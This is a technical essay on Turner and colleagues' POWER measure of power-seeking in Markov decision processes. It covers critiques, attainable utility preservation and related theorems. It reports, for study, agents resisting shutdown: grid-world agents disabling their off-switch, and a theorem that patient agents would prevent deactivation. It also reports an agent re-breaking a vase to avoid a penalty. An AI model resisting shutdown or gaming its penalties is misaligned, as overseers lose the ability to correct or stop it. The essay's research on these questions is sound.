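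In a reply to the forum version of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a reader called Adam thought that this only moved the subjective choice to the agent's interface. An engineer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the start, being caught, and living happily ever after. Being caught and living happily ever after would both be terminal states with a POWER of 1/2, so avoiding the ghost would not be power-seeking. Adam expected the need for good performance to rule out such crude models in practice, and the need for simplicity to rule out Ofer's blog.

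Turner answered that he didn't need one correct interface. To predict what a system will do, we list the interfaces its designers might give it, choose a goal distribution for each, and apply the theory to each. He thought it plausible that the choice would rarely change the result much, but he did not claim to have shown it.

Another of Ofer's examples shows how much the interface can matter. A sales chatbot's state is all the text in the conversation so far, including anything it writes after the customer has closed the browser. Each new message leads to a new state, so POWER is the same everywhere under uniform goals. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because nothing that happens to the customer can affect the chatbot's ability to produce text. To know whether the chatbot gains power by taking over other computers, we have to include those computers in the states, which will change the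 POWER figures.

This is a good answer for a system with a known interface. But a person or a company has no specification that lists its states, so anyone calculating their POWER has to draw up the list, and Ofer's objection still applies.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's example is harder to answer because it changes the environment itself, not just its description. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can never leave once it enters. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

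Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the agent can stay in any of them. Under uniform goals it can always choose the best of ten draws, so its POWER is 10/11, or 0.91, compared with 1/2 for the shutdown state that Dreamland replaced. Taking the majority across orbits doesn't change the result. If Dreamland is large enough, its visit patterns include a copy of those available elsewhere, and Proposition 6.6 then gives its states at least as much POWER as the alternatives for most distributions. This is absurd by the ordinary notion of power, because the agent can affect nothing outside Dreamland.

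Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for anyone who uses such results to argue that AI systems will resist shutdown. If they accept that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there, then the danger could easily be removed by giving AI systems a Dreamland and teaching them about it. Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all substantially similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but he thinks it gives up the argument from counting states. If ten states can count for little more than one, we can infer little about how agents would treat shutdown from the fact that a model represents it as a single state.

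As a defence of POWER as a measure, the second reply is the natural one, and it is easy to express in the formula. The uniform distribution treats the rewards of any two states as unrelated, however alike the states are. We can instead give similar states correlated rewards. Let the reward of each Dreamland state be a weighted average of one uniform draw that all ten share and another of its own, with a weight of w on its own draw. The agent gets no choice over the shared part, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is

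$$(1-w)\cdot\tfrac12+w\cdot\tfrac{10}{11}.$$

When w is 0.1, this is 0.54, barely more than the POWER of being shut down. When w is 0, Dreamland is worth the same as a single terminal state.

The modeller now has to choose w. For example, in a room of two quite different states, where the agent can stay in either or move between them, the agent has a POWER of 2/3. Dreamland has more POWER than this room if w is above about 0.41, and less if w is below that. The graph doesn't determine which ranking is right, so the modeller has to judge how much the difference between two ways of counting sheep could matter to an agent. Sattarov's definition requires much the same judgement, about which outcomes are relevant.

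Correlated rewards also conflict with the orbit method. Take a process with only the ten Dreamland states and the two in the room, and suppose that all ten Dreamland states share a single reward draw while the room's two states have one each. The room then has POWER 2/3 and Dreamland has 1/2. But the orbit of this distribution includes every way of choosing which ten of the twelve states share a draw. Of these 66 versions, 45 give Dreamland more POWER, 20 give a tie, and only the original gives the room more. The swapping was supposed to make the comparison neutral, but it breaks up the group of similar states. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to defend a particular distribution on its merits and cannot appeal to what holds for most of its versions.

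The same adjustment applies to the states on the other side of the comparison. A Pac-Man player who stays alive may be able to choose among a thousand final screens. Under uniform goals, staying alive then has a POWER of 0.999, compared with 0.5 for being caught. But many of those screens differ only in trivial ways, such as which dots are left. If nine tenths of each screen's reward comes from a single random draw shared by all the screens, the POWER of staying alive falls to 0.55. It cannot fall below 0.5, however strongly the rewards are correlated, as long as each screen has the same average reward as being caught.

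## Judging an action, then a whole policy

Once every state has a POWER value, we can use the values to judge actions. Turner and colleagues compare two actions, a and a′, that are both available in the same state s. By their Definition 5.6, a seeks more POWER than a′ at discount rate γ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\left[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\left[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right].$$

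Here T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state after action a, so each side is the average POWER of the states an action might lead to, and the POWER of s itself does not appear.

The averaging matters when an action's result depends on chance. Suppose a safe action leads to a choice between two terminal states, which has a POWER of 2/3 under uniform goals. A risky action leads with equal probability to a choice among ten terminal states or to shutdown, so its expected POWER is the average of 10/11 and 1/2, or about 0.70. The risky action seeks power compared with the safe one, although half the time it leaves the agent with less power. If the chance of reaching the ten-state choice were below about 0.41, the safe action would seek power compared with the risky one.

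An action seeks power only in comparison with another action. An action that leaves three options open seeks power compared with one that leads to shutdown, but not compared with one that leaves five options open. The definition also sets no minimum margin. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner described someone with shopping to do who can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you". Asking for the lift seeks power compared with the insult, because it keeps one more way of getting around and gives up nothing else. Ordinary politeness is power-seeking in this sense, so calling an action "power-seeking" is not very informative without specifying the alternative and the size of the difference.

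The formula uses "at least as great as", whereas the 2019 post that introduced the candy graph used "greater than". Under the paper's version, two actions that lead to equally powerful states each seek more POWER than the other, and every action seeks more POWER than itself. An agent in the *off* state, where every action leads back to *off*, would be seeking power at every step. Turner and colleagues add "strictly" to exclude ties. In the comparisons below, an action seeks power only if its expected POWER is strictly greater than the other action's.

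### From actions to a policy

Definition 5.6 is about actions. In their conclusion, Turner and colleagues describe optimal policies as seeking power "by taking POWER-seeking actions", but they do not specify how many such actions a policy must take, or in which states. A small graph from the 2019 post makes the difficulty visible:

```
1 ───► 2 ───► 5 ───► 6
│      │      │
▼      ▼      ▼
3      4      7

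3, 4, 6 and 7 are terminal. The agent cannot stay in 1, 2 or 5.
```

From state 2 onwards this is the candy graph with new labels. Under uniform goals, as γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on how many terminal states the agent can still reach. It is 4/5 at state 1, 3/4 at state 2, 2/3 at state 5 and 1/2 at each terminal state. The agent can take three routes, if we treat 6 and 7 as interchangeable ends:

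| | 1–3 | 1–2–4 | 1–2–5–end |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER after each move | 0.50 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.67, 0.50 |
| Seeks power at 1, compared with the other action | no | yes | yes |
| Seeks power at 2, compared with the other action | never gets there | no | yes |
| Makes the maximal choice in every state it visits | no | no | yes |
| Sum of POWER above 0.5 after each move | 0 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Change in POWER from first state to last | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

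The rule closest to the paper compares a policy's action in a named state with a named alternative. By this rule, a policy that takes the route 1–2–4 seeks power at state 1 and gives it up at state 2, but the rule does not combine these verdicts into one for the whole policy. Counting the power-seeking choices would not help much, because a policy also assigns actions to states it never visits. For example, a policy might go from 1 to 3 while assigning "go to 5" to state 2, which it never reaches. This policy and the one that takes 1–2–4 each make the power-seeking choice in one of the first two states. Yet an agent following the first policy loses all its options immediately, while an agent following the second keeps most of them for one more step. It therefore makes sense to judge a policy only in the states it can reach.

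A stricter rule requires a policy to be maximal, meaning that in every state it takes an action that leads to the greatest expected POWER. Only 1–2–5–end passes, and either action is allowed at 5 because the two tie. The rule has an odd consequence if we let the agent stay in state 1. There are then five places where it can settle, so the POWER of state 1 is 5/6. Staying leads back to 5/6 and going to state 2 leads to 3/4, so the maximal policy stays in state 1 forever and never uses the options it keeps open.

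Averaged over uniformly distributed goals, an agent following this policy gets a reward of 1/2 per step, the same as a switched-off agent, although it could have averaged 5/6. On the dispositional view, it is still a powerful agent. But the policy is a poor model of how people behave, or of what they fear from an ambitious agent. As the 2019 post points out, consumers gain money in order to spend it. A rule that requires the maximal choice at every state would classify nearly all purposeful behaviour as not power-seeking, because an agent with a goal eventually has to give up some options to achieve it.

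We could instead score the whole path, but the result depends heavily on how we combine the POWER of its states. The change in POWER from first state to last is the same for every route in the original graph, because they all start at 4/5 and end at 1/2. A discounted average of POWER, with the same weights as rewards, hardly separates the routes. At γ = 0.99 the three score 0.500, 0.502 and 0.504, because nearly all the weight falls on the end state. The simple sum in the table gives the order most people would expect, but it depends on how finely the modeller divides time. If we split the move from 1 to 2 into ten shorter moves through a corridor, the sum for 1–2–4 rises from 0.25 to 2.5, although the agent faces the same choices.

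The 2019 post gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. According to the post, whether he gained power is an ill-posed question, because taking the money was power-seeking and burning it threw power away.

Suppose the clown can go home for good or steal the money, and that the theft always succeeds. Once rich, he can keep the money, spend it all on one of three permanent things, or burn it and go home. As γ approaches 1, being rich has a POWER of 5/6 and being at home has 1/2, so stealing seeks power compared with going home. Burning the money gives up 1/3 compared with keeping it. Spending it gives up the same amount, because each purchase is a terminal state, like being at home. Burning and spending differ in how much the clown wants the result, which POWER does not measure.

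The clown ends up exactly where he would have been if he had gone straight home, so both policies have the same net change in POWER. But the sum along the path is higher for the theft. The most informative description of a policy is still a list of separate verdicts on its actions, with the alternative stated for each. A single label discards most of this information, and the label depends on the rule we chose.

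### Doing nothing as the alternative

One way to avoid picking a different alternative in each state is to compare every action with doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, built a method for AI agents around this comparison. They wanted to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody thought to mention vases in its goal. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

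$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|.$$

Qᵢ(s, a) is the greatest total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a first, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by λ, and maximises its assigned reward minus the result.

The penalty is closely related to Definition 5.6. If we drop the absolute value signs and average over uniform goals, each term becomes γ²/(1 − γ) times the difference in expected POWER between a and doing nothing. With the absolute values in place, gains for one goal cannot cancel losses for another. Suppose that doing nothing in state 5 takes the agent to 7. Going to 6 instead leaves its POWER at 1/2, but AUP penalises the move because a randomly drawn goal gains or loses 1/3 per step on average. AUP therefore measures how much an action changes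 the agent's abilities, including changes other than power-seeking.

The absolute values also mean that AUP penalises gains as well as losses. We would not mind an agent becoming better at the goal we really want, but penalising gains helps discourage it from evading shutdown. If someone will switch the agent off unless it acts, evading the switch-off raises its ability to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested this in one of five small grid worlds, where the agent could disable its off-switch. A version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version accepted shutdown and also behaved as intended in the other four worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since extended the idea from these reward totals to arbitrary scoring functions.

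A strong penalty makes the agent behave somewhat like the policy that never uses its options. In these grid worlds, reaching the assigned goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. When λ was above 1, the penalty outweighed the reward, and the agent never finished its task.

When this comparison is used to judge policies, the result depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. If an idle agent stays in state 1, moving from state 1 to state 2 leaves it with less POWER than doing nothing, 3/4 instead of 5/6. If state 3 represents shutdown and an idle agent ends up there, the same move seeks power, because it leaves the agent with much more POWER than doing nothing.

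The result also depends on whether we compare the agent with one that has never acted or with one that stops acting now. The clown who has burned the money is no better or worse off than one who never stole anything and went home. But if we compare each step with stopping at that point, he gained 1/3 by stealing and lost 1/3 by burning. AUP uses this step-by-step comparison because comparing the agent with one that has never acted can reward it for undoing its own work. In one of the grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Agents that compared themselves with one that had never acted took the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, since this removed the continuing penalty for the vase being intact.

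The step-by-step comparison can also fail. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Turner an example from the researcher Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and unless it closes the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Closing the door therefore leaves the agent better able to achieve goals that involve vases than doing nothing would. AUP penalises closing the door, and a comparison of POWER would count it as power-seeking. Turner said he didn't know of a clean solution.

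AUP and Definition 5.6 also share a problem with delay. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. After one idle step it can still do so, and both Q-values and POWER are calculated on the assumption that it will act as well as possible from then on. Disabling the switch immediately therefore scores almost the same as waiting, even though a policy of waiting ends in shutdown. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli calculate that, for an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty is only 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate in their experiments. Their solution is to compare one action followed by several idle steps with idling throughout. The same solution would work for POWER, but the definition would then compare short plans instead of single actions.

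In some environments, the agent cannot do nothing. Turner's example in the interview is a branching tree in which the agent must always move forward and always closes off some options. He suggested that a good default policy preserves the agent's power to pursue goals that people might give it later, though he recalled concluding that this answer was incomplete. Filan proposed a default that maintains the agent's present level of power, which Turner found plausible. With that default, an action would count as power-seeking only if it raised the agent's POWER above its present level, and a perfectly patient agent has no such action.

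### Why a patient agent cannot expect to gain POWER

POWER already accounts for everything the agent could do later. An agent in state s can take any available action a and then act optimally from the state it reaches, so s must be worth at least as much as that plan.

To make this exact, recall that POWER equals 1 − γ times the best total the agent can expect from its next state onwards, averaged over goals. For each goal, the best action is at least as good as a. Hence

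$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\left[V^{*}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\right].$$

Rearranging the definition of POWER for the next state s′ gives

$$V^{*}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}[R(s')]+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma),$$

and substituting this into the first line gives, for any action a,

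$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}[R(s')]+\gamma\,\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\Big].$$

Turner and colleagues derive this inequality while proving a slightly weaker lemma, which they use to bound the difference in POWER between neighbouring states. The inequality also means that an action can raise expected POWER by at most 1 − γ times the gap between the next state's expected POWER and its average reward. Under uniform goals, the gain is therefore below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

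A corridor shows the largest gain in POWER that the inequality allows. Suppose the agent's only action leads to a state where it can choose among three terminal states. At γ = 0.9, its POWER is 0.725 in the corridor, as in the earlier example of a forced step, and rises to 0.75 when it reaches the choice. The agent gains POWER because it no longer has to wait a step to choose, so the gain is smaller for a more patient agent.

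As γ approaches 1, the gain disappears. Turner proves in his thesis that, in this limit, an agent never gains POWER by moving to a state it can reach with certainty. Actions can still differ in how much POWER they lose. In the numbered graph, going from 1 to 3 loses 0.30 in one step. The longest route loses 0.05, then 0.08, then 0.17, for the same total. At state 1, the move to state 2 seeks power because it loses less POWER than the move to state 3.

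Turner proves that if every state can be reached from every other, all states have equal POWER in the limit of perfect patience, so no action loses POWER here either. Under the "at least as great" version of Definition 5.6, every action then counts as seeking more POWER than every other action, and under the strict version none does. When the agent is less than perfectly patient, small differences in POWER remain, like the one between the earlier states A and B.

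This is quite different from the everyday idea of gaining power. We would normally say that a clown becomes more powerful by stealing millions of dollars. But in the version where the theft always succeeds, his POWER as γ approaches 1 is 5/6 both before and after, because he could already be sure of getting the money. Similarly, if a junior official could certainly become a minister by taking the right steps, and is patient enough, he has at least as much POWER as the minister.

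The everyday idea of gaining power partly holds when outcomes are uncertain, because the inequality concerns an average over outcomes and a single outcome can be better than the average. If an agent's only action leads with equal probability to the three-way choice or to shutdown, its POWER beforehand approaches 0.625, and then rises to 0.75 or falls to 0.5. If the clown's theft fails nine times in ten and failure means prison for life, his POWER beforehand is below 0.7, so a successful theft makes him more powerful. Most real attempts to gain power are uncertain, which may be why the certain case sounds so strange. The formula also assumes that the agent knows the best route and follows it, whereas real officials often don't know how to become ministers.

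An agent can therefore gain POWER without seeking it, as the agent in the corridor does because it has no alternative, or seek POWER and still lose some, as the agent that goes from 1 to 2 does. Definition 5.6 compares two possible futures, whereas "seeking power" in ordinary speech suggests an increase over time. For patient agents, "preserving power" would be more accurate than "acquiring power".

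### The agent's motive

Suppose an agent can enter a railway station or go home for good. From the station it can take a train to any of three towns and settle there, or stay in the station. Under uniform goals, as γ approaches 1, the station's POWER approaches 4/5, and home's is 1/2.

A traveller enters the station to catch a train, while a trainspotter enters because he likes stations and would enter even if he could never leave. They take the same action in the same state, so under Definition 5.6 both seek power compared with going home. The definition depends only on the state, the two actions, the probabilities of what follows, the discount rate and the goal distribution, not on the agent's own goal. Someone who enters by mistake or after tossing a coin therefore also counts as seeking power.

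The result is stranger when we judge the whole policy. The trainspotter stays in the station for ever, so he makes the maximal choice every time, while the traveller boards a train and gives up 0.3. By the strict rule for policies, the trainspotter is therefore more power-seeking, even though the trains are useless to him and only the traveller wanted the station as a means to something else. Bostrom's thesis was about things that agents pursue as means, but the definition identifies states that would serve as means to many goals, whether or not this agent uses them that way.

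Two of the inputs, the discount rate and the goal distribution, can make the verdict depend on the agent's preferences again. If we use the agent's own discount rate, two agents that behave identically can get different verdicts because one is more patient. This can happen when one action leads to a choice between two options now and another leads to a choice among three later. If a modeller puts all the probability on the agent's actual goal, almost any sensible action counts as power-seeking.

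Leaving out motive lets us judge an action without knowing what the agent wants. To find out whether an agent enters the station for the sake of its options, we would have to change those options and see whether it still enters. If the trains stop running, the station and home both have a POWER of 1/2, and entering the station no longer counts as seeking power. The trainspotter still goes in, but the traveller no longer has a reason to.

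## Checking whether most goals call for seeking power

Whether an action seeks power depends on the states it leads to, but the worry about ambitious machines concerns what agents have reason to do. Tarsney notes that Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power in their founding papers, but that many later researchers have identified it as something agents with very different goals might pursue. To test that idea, we have to count the goals for which a power-seeking action is the best choice.

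### The probability that an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of action a in state s as the probability that a goal drawn from the distribution has some optimal policy that takes a there:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)=\mathbb{P}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left(\exists\,\pi^{*}\text{ optimal for }R\text{ at }\gamma:\ \pi^{*}(s)=a\right).$$

If two actions tie under some goal, that goal counts for both, so the probabilities for a state's actions can add up to more than 1.

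In the candy graph, an agent that waits gets a score per step of y, a weighted average of the reward of *wait* and the better of chocolate and hug. Under uniform goals, candy scores below y with probability y. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of y:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{start},\text{wait},\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{6}.$$

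When γ is near 0, waiting is optimal for half of all goals. The share is 65% at γ = 0.9 and approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1. The POWER of *wait* stays at 2/3 and that of candy at 1/2 throughout. An impatient agent cares almost entirely about the reward of the next state, here *wait* or candy, but a state's POWER excludes its own reward.

With other goals the share can fall below half, as it did at γ = 0.5 for the six goals used at the start.

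### When one action offers a copy of the other's options

These percentages depend on the goal distribution. To avoid choosing one, Turner and colleagues look for environments in which the result holds for most versions of every goal, in the orbit sense explained earlier. Their Proposition 6.9 gives a test that covers POWER and optimality probability together. We can illustrate it by putting the earlier states x and y behind a common start:

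```
start ───► x ───► A
  │
  └──────► y ───► B
           │
           └────► C

A, B and C are terminal.
```

To compare actions a and a′ in state s, we list the visit patterns of the policies that take each action. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every pattern for a′ into a pattern for a. Then two results hold at every discount rate, each for most distributions. If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′. If no other action at s gives access to the states that a and a′ lead to, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′.

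In this graph, the earlier swap of x with y and A with B meets the condition, and both provisos hold. Going to y therefore seeks power for most distributions and is optimal for most goals.

The proof applies the swapping argument from the POWER proof to the choice between the two routes. If a goal makes going to x strictly better, the swapped goal makes going to y strictly better, even if C is worthless. Each goal that favours x therefore has its own swapped goal that favours y.

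Some goals that favour y are left over. If a goal rewards a single state, going to x is optimal when that state is x or A, and going to y is optimal when it is y, B or C. A reward at *start* makes no difference, so three of these goals favour y and two favour x. If goals are uniformly distributed, going to y is optimal for half of them when γ is near 0, about 62% when γ = 0.5, and two thirds when γ is near 1.

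One proviso rules out going back from x to *start*. If the agent could go back, it would still have all of y's options after choosing x, so x would not be as limited as its own patterns suggest. The other proviso rules out shortcuts. If *start* also had direct routes to B and C, y would still have more POWER than x under uniform goals as γ approaches 1 (2/3 against 1/2). But going to y would be optimal for only a sixth of goals, and going to x for a third, because most agents that wanted B or C would go there directly.

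Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they expect optimal policies to tend to avoid doing so. But they acknowledge that the swapping condition is hard to satisfy. The candy graph also fails it, because the route to candy is one step shorter than the others.

### Where very patient agents end up

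The mismatch in the candy graph disappears if we ignore everything temporary. Turner and colleagues do this by considering agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. If the agent settles in chocolate, chocolate's share is 1. If it alternates between two states for ever, each state's share is 1/2. Turner and colleagues call each such set of long-run shares a recurrent state distribution.

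Their Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run patterns available from the same state. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one, and that no useful pattern outside the two sets visits any state that they use. Then, for most goal distributions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal pattern. If the larger set also has a useful pattern that the swap does not produce, the reverse is not true.

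In the candy graph, the larger set consists of settling in chocolate and settling in hug, and the smaller set consists of settling in candy. We swap candy with chocolate, and the theorem applies.

Corollary 6.14 takes the smaller set to be a single state in which the agent can settle, and the larger set to be everything else it could do in the long run. If the agent could also settle in at least one other state, agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in the chosen one. For example, a robot could stand still at the centre of a room forever, but for most goals it does better elsewhere, although it may cross the centre on its way. If shutdown is a terminal state, however, the robot cannot pass through it, so it has to avoid shutdown completely to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically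 could.

They also apply the corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but not its usual score. In their example, a ghost is about to catch the player, who dies by going left but can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going in other directions. Dying leads to a terminal state that shows the final screen. Some goals reward that screen most, and for these going left is optimal. But if we swap its reward with that of another final screen, we get a goal for which the player should stay alive. With a thousand other final screens within reach, and no two states with equal rewards, this screen is best in at most one in 1,001 of the versions of any goal that we can make by rearranging its rewards among the states.

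This calculation counts every screen as a separate state and gives every version of a goal equal weight, and both choices are open to the objections discussed earlier. It also shows only that most goals make it optimal for Pac-Man not to die *now*. This is narrower than saying that Pac-Man wants to live, because many of the other final screens may also show a death, later in the game.

The theorem needs exact copies, which are harder to find when chance affects the results of actions irregularly, as Turner and colleagues note. Suppose each choice at *wait* has a one-in-ten chance of giving the other result, so an agent that picks chocolate sometimes gets the hug, and vice versa. No long-run pattern available after waiting is now a copy of candy, which is still certain. Consider a goal that gives every state a reward of 1 except for one state, which gets 0. If that state is candy, waiting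 is better. If it is chocolate or hug, waiting earns at most 0.9 and candy earns 1. If it is *start* or *wait*, there is a tie. In this orbit, therefore, two goals favor candy and one favors waiting. Waiting is still optimal for 63% of goals under the uniform distribution, so a small amount of noise removes the guarantee that covered every orbit but leaves the result for the most familiar distribution unchanged.

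### When the powerful state is a detour

It is tempting to think that optimal policies must seek power by definition, since POWER is itself an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues prove that this is wrong. In their example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, for uniform goals and in the limit as γ approaches 1. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of goals, while going north-east is optimal for two thirds. This graph gives the same four numbers:

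```
start ───► north ───► north-east ───► east
  │                       ▲
  └───────────────────────┘

The agent can stay in any state except start.
```

From *north* a patient agent can settle in any of three states, and from *north-east* in either of two. But an agent that begins at *start* needs to go north only if its goal gives *north* the highest reward. If *north-east* or *east* has the highest reward, the direct route gets the agent there one step sooner, and that extra step there is worth more than a step in *north*.

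POWER ranks the two moves the other way because it takes account of how much each goal gains or loses. For the third of goals that prefer *north*, being there instead of in *north-east* is worth 1/4 per step on average. For the other goals, a patient agent in *north* loses almost nothing, because one step of delay hardly affects an endless future. The average gain is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Optimality probability only counts which action is better for each goal, so a tiny loss for two thirds of goals outweighs a large gain for one third. Turner and colleagues loosely describe the difference between the two measures as a contrast between a mean and a median.

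Even when no detour is involved, the state with more POWER, which is a mean over goals, may not be the optimal choice for most goals. In the earlier example with rewards of 100 at A, 1 at B and 1 at C, each under a different goal, x has far more POWER than y. If we put both states behind a common start, as above, going to x is optimal for only one of the three goals.

By Proposition B.1, an action can seek more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Proposition B.4 extends this to claims about most distributions. *North* has at least as much POWER as *north-east* for most distributions in the patient limit, because everything the agent can do in the long run from *north-east* it can also do from *north*. If going north were also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, this would have to hold for the uniform distribution, which is the only member of its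 orbit. Going north is less likely to be optimal under that distribution, so having at least as much POWER for most distributions does not guarantee being at least as likely to be optimal for most.

This example also shows why Theorem 6.13 is about where agents end up, not how they get there. A one-step delay doesn't change average reward, so for every goal, an agent that strictly maximises average reward has some optimal policy that goes north. When γ is just below 1, the delay affects the agent's discounted return, and for most goals the agent takes the direct route. Turner and colleagues leave the link between these two kinds of agent to future work.

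Turner and colleagues identify a situation in which the two measures agree. An agent chooses between two actions that lead to long-run patterns with nothing in common, and the patterns on one side include a copy of those on the other. The side with more patterns then tends to have more POWER for perfectly patient agents and to contain the best outcome. The agent can't take a detour, because neither action leads to the outcomes on the other side. They think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is the obvious example.

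### When most goals favour the state with no choices

Detours are not the only problem. An early version of the paper by Turner and colleagues has an example in which each road leads somewhere different, but the road to a dead end is the more popular one:

```
fork ───► glade
  │
  └─────► oasis ───► rock ───► mountains
                      │
                      └──────► house

Glade, mountains and house are terminal.
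```

An agent at the oasis will still have a choice to make, while an agent in the glade has none left. Going to the oasis therefore seeks power at every discount rate above 0, as it should on any reasonable notion of power. Each state's reward in the example is drawn independently from a skewed distribution, in which the probability of a reward below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. The average reward is 2/3, but more than half are higher than that.

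Going to the glade gives the agent a single reward for ever. With γ at 0.12, going to the oasis gives it a mixture: 88% of the weight is on the oasis, about 11% on the rock, and just over 1% on the better of the mountains and the house. A mixture of several draws tends to lie closer to the average than a single draw does. Since a single draw is above the average more often than not, it has a slight advantage over the mixture. The choice between the mountains and the house could make up for this, but an agent this impatient gives it almost no weight.

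The set-up described cannot produce the paper's figure of about 91% for the probability that going to the glade is optimal. If the mixture is worth y, the glade beats it with probability 1 − y². The mixture averages at least 2/3, so y² averages at least 4/9, and the glade's chance cannot exceed 5/9. At γ = 0.12 it is 50.9%. The counterexample still works, because the glade is optimal for more goals than the oasis, though the margin is only about two percentage points.

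Under uniform goals, the same graph and discount rate give the oasis a majority of 50.2%. So changing the distribution of rewards can change which action is more likely to be optimal, even if all states are treated alike. The early version includes a theorem that no test based only on the graph can always determine which of two actions is more likely to be optimal.

With more extreme goals, the majority favouring the dead end can reach around 90%. Suppose that under each goal, nine states in ten have rewards close to 1 and the rest have rewards close to 0. If the other road passes through a long series of different states before it reaches a choice, and the agent is impatient enough to care mainly about the rewards along the way, that road will be worth about 0.9 per step. The dead end's single state beats that for close to nine goals in ten. Someone with a decent job might decline a long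 and uncertain route to a wider choice of careers for similar reasons.

### Turner's correction

Turner had at first made a stronger claim, that power-seeking was provably convergently instrumental. Soon afterward, in late 2019, he published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with how he had interpreted one of his theorems.

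The correction uses an example that Shah suggested. A school-leaver can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third. They can still go to college after trade school. Trade school therefore gives more power, since it keeps all three careers open. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two thirds of the time.

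If each career's reward is drawn from a uniform distribution and the years of study give no reward, then at γ = 0.9 being at trade school has a POWER of 0.70 and being at college has 0.67. But at any discount rate between 0 and 1, trade school is the best first step only for the third of people whose favourite career requires it. When γ is below about 0.82, trade school has less POWER than college, because the delay in reaching the other two careers lowers its POWER too much.

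Turner concluded that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out the future states with the most resources or power. Such a theorem would have let us predict an agent's destination from a map of powerful states, without knowing where the agent was. But powerful states are sometimes too far out of the way. If the direct route to college closed, everyone who wanted one of its two careers would have to go through trade school first, and trade school would be the best first step for every goal. The closure would change the school-leaver's starting position without changing trade school's POWER.

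The theorem that had misled Turner was partly circular. It divided the POWER of a state among the courses of action available there, giving each a share equal to the probability that it was optimal multiplied by its average score when it was. As a reader explained in a comment under the correction, if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it must be at least K times as likely to be optimal. In the candy graph, as γ approaches 1, waiting contributes 1/2 to the POWER of *start* and candy contributes 1/4. We get the 1/2 by multiplying the fraction of goals for which waiting is optimal, two thirds, by its average score for those goals, 3/4, so we can't then use it as evidence that waiting is optimal for most goals. As Turner acknowledged, we learn nothing from the theorem unless we already know how likely each course is to be optimal.

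He softened the wording of the earlier post but did not withdraw its proofs. He still thought that most agents would stay alive in Pac-Man and avoid ending a game of tic-tac-toe early, though only in the limit of perfect patience. He also thought there was "a pretty good chance" of a fully general theorem that agents, from a given starting state, tend to seek states that give them more control over the future. The 2021 paper rules this out if control is measured by POWER, because it describes an agent that starts from a fixed state and, for most goals, moves to the less powerful of two neighbouring states.

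## Choosing between POWER and other formal measures

Some alternatives to POWER leave goals out altogether, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a goal distribution. Others rank two situations only when the ranking would hold for almost any distribution of goals. The most widely used alternative is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe.

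### Empowerment

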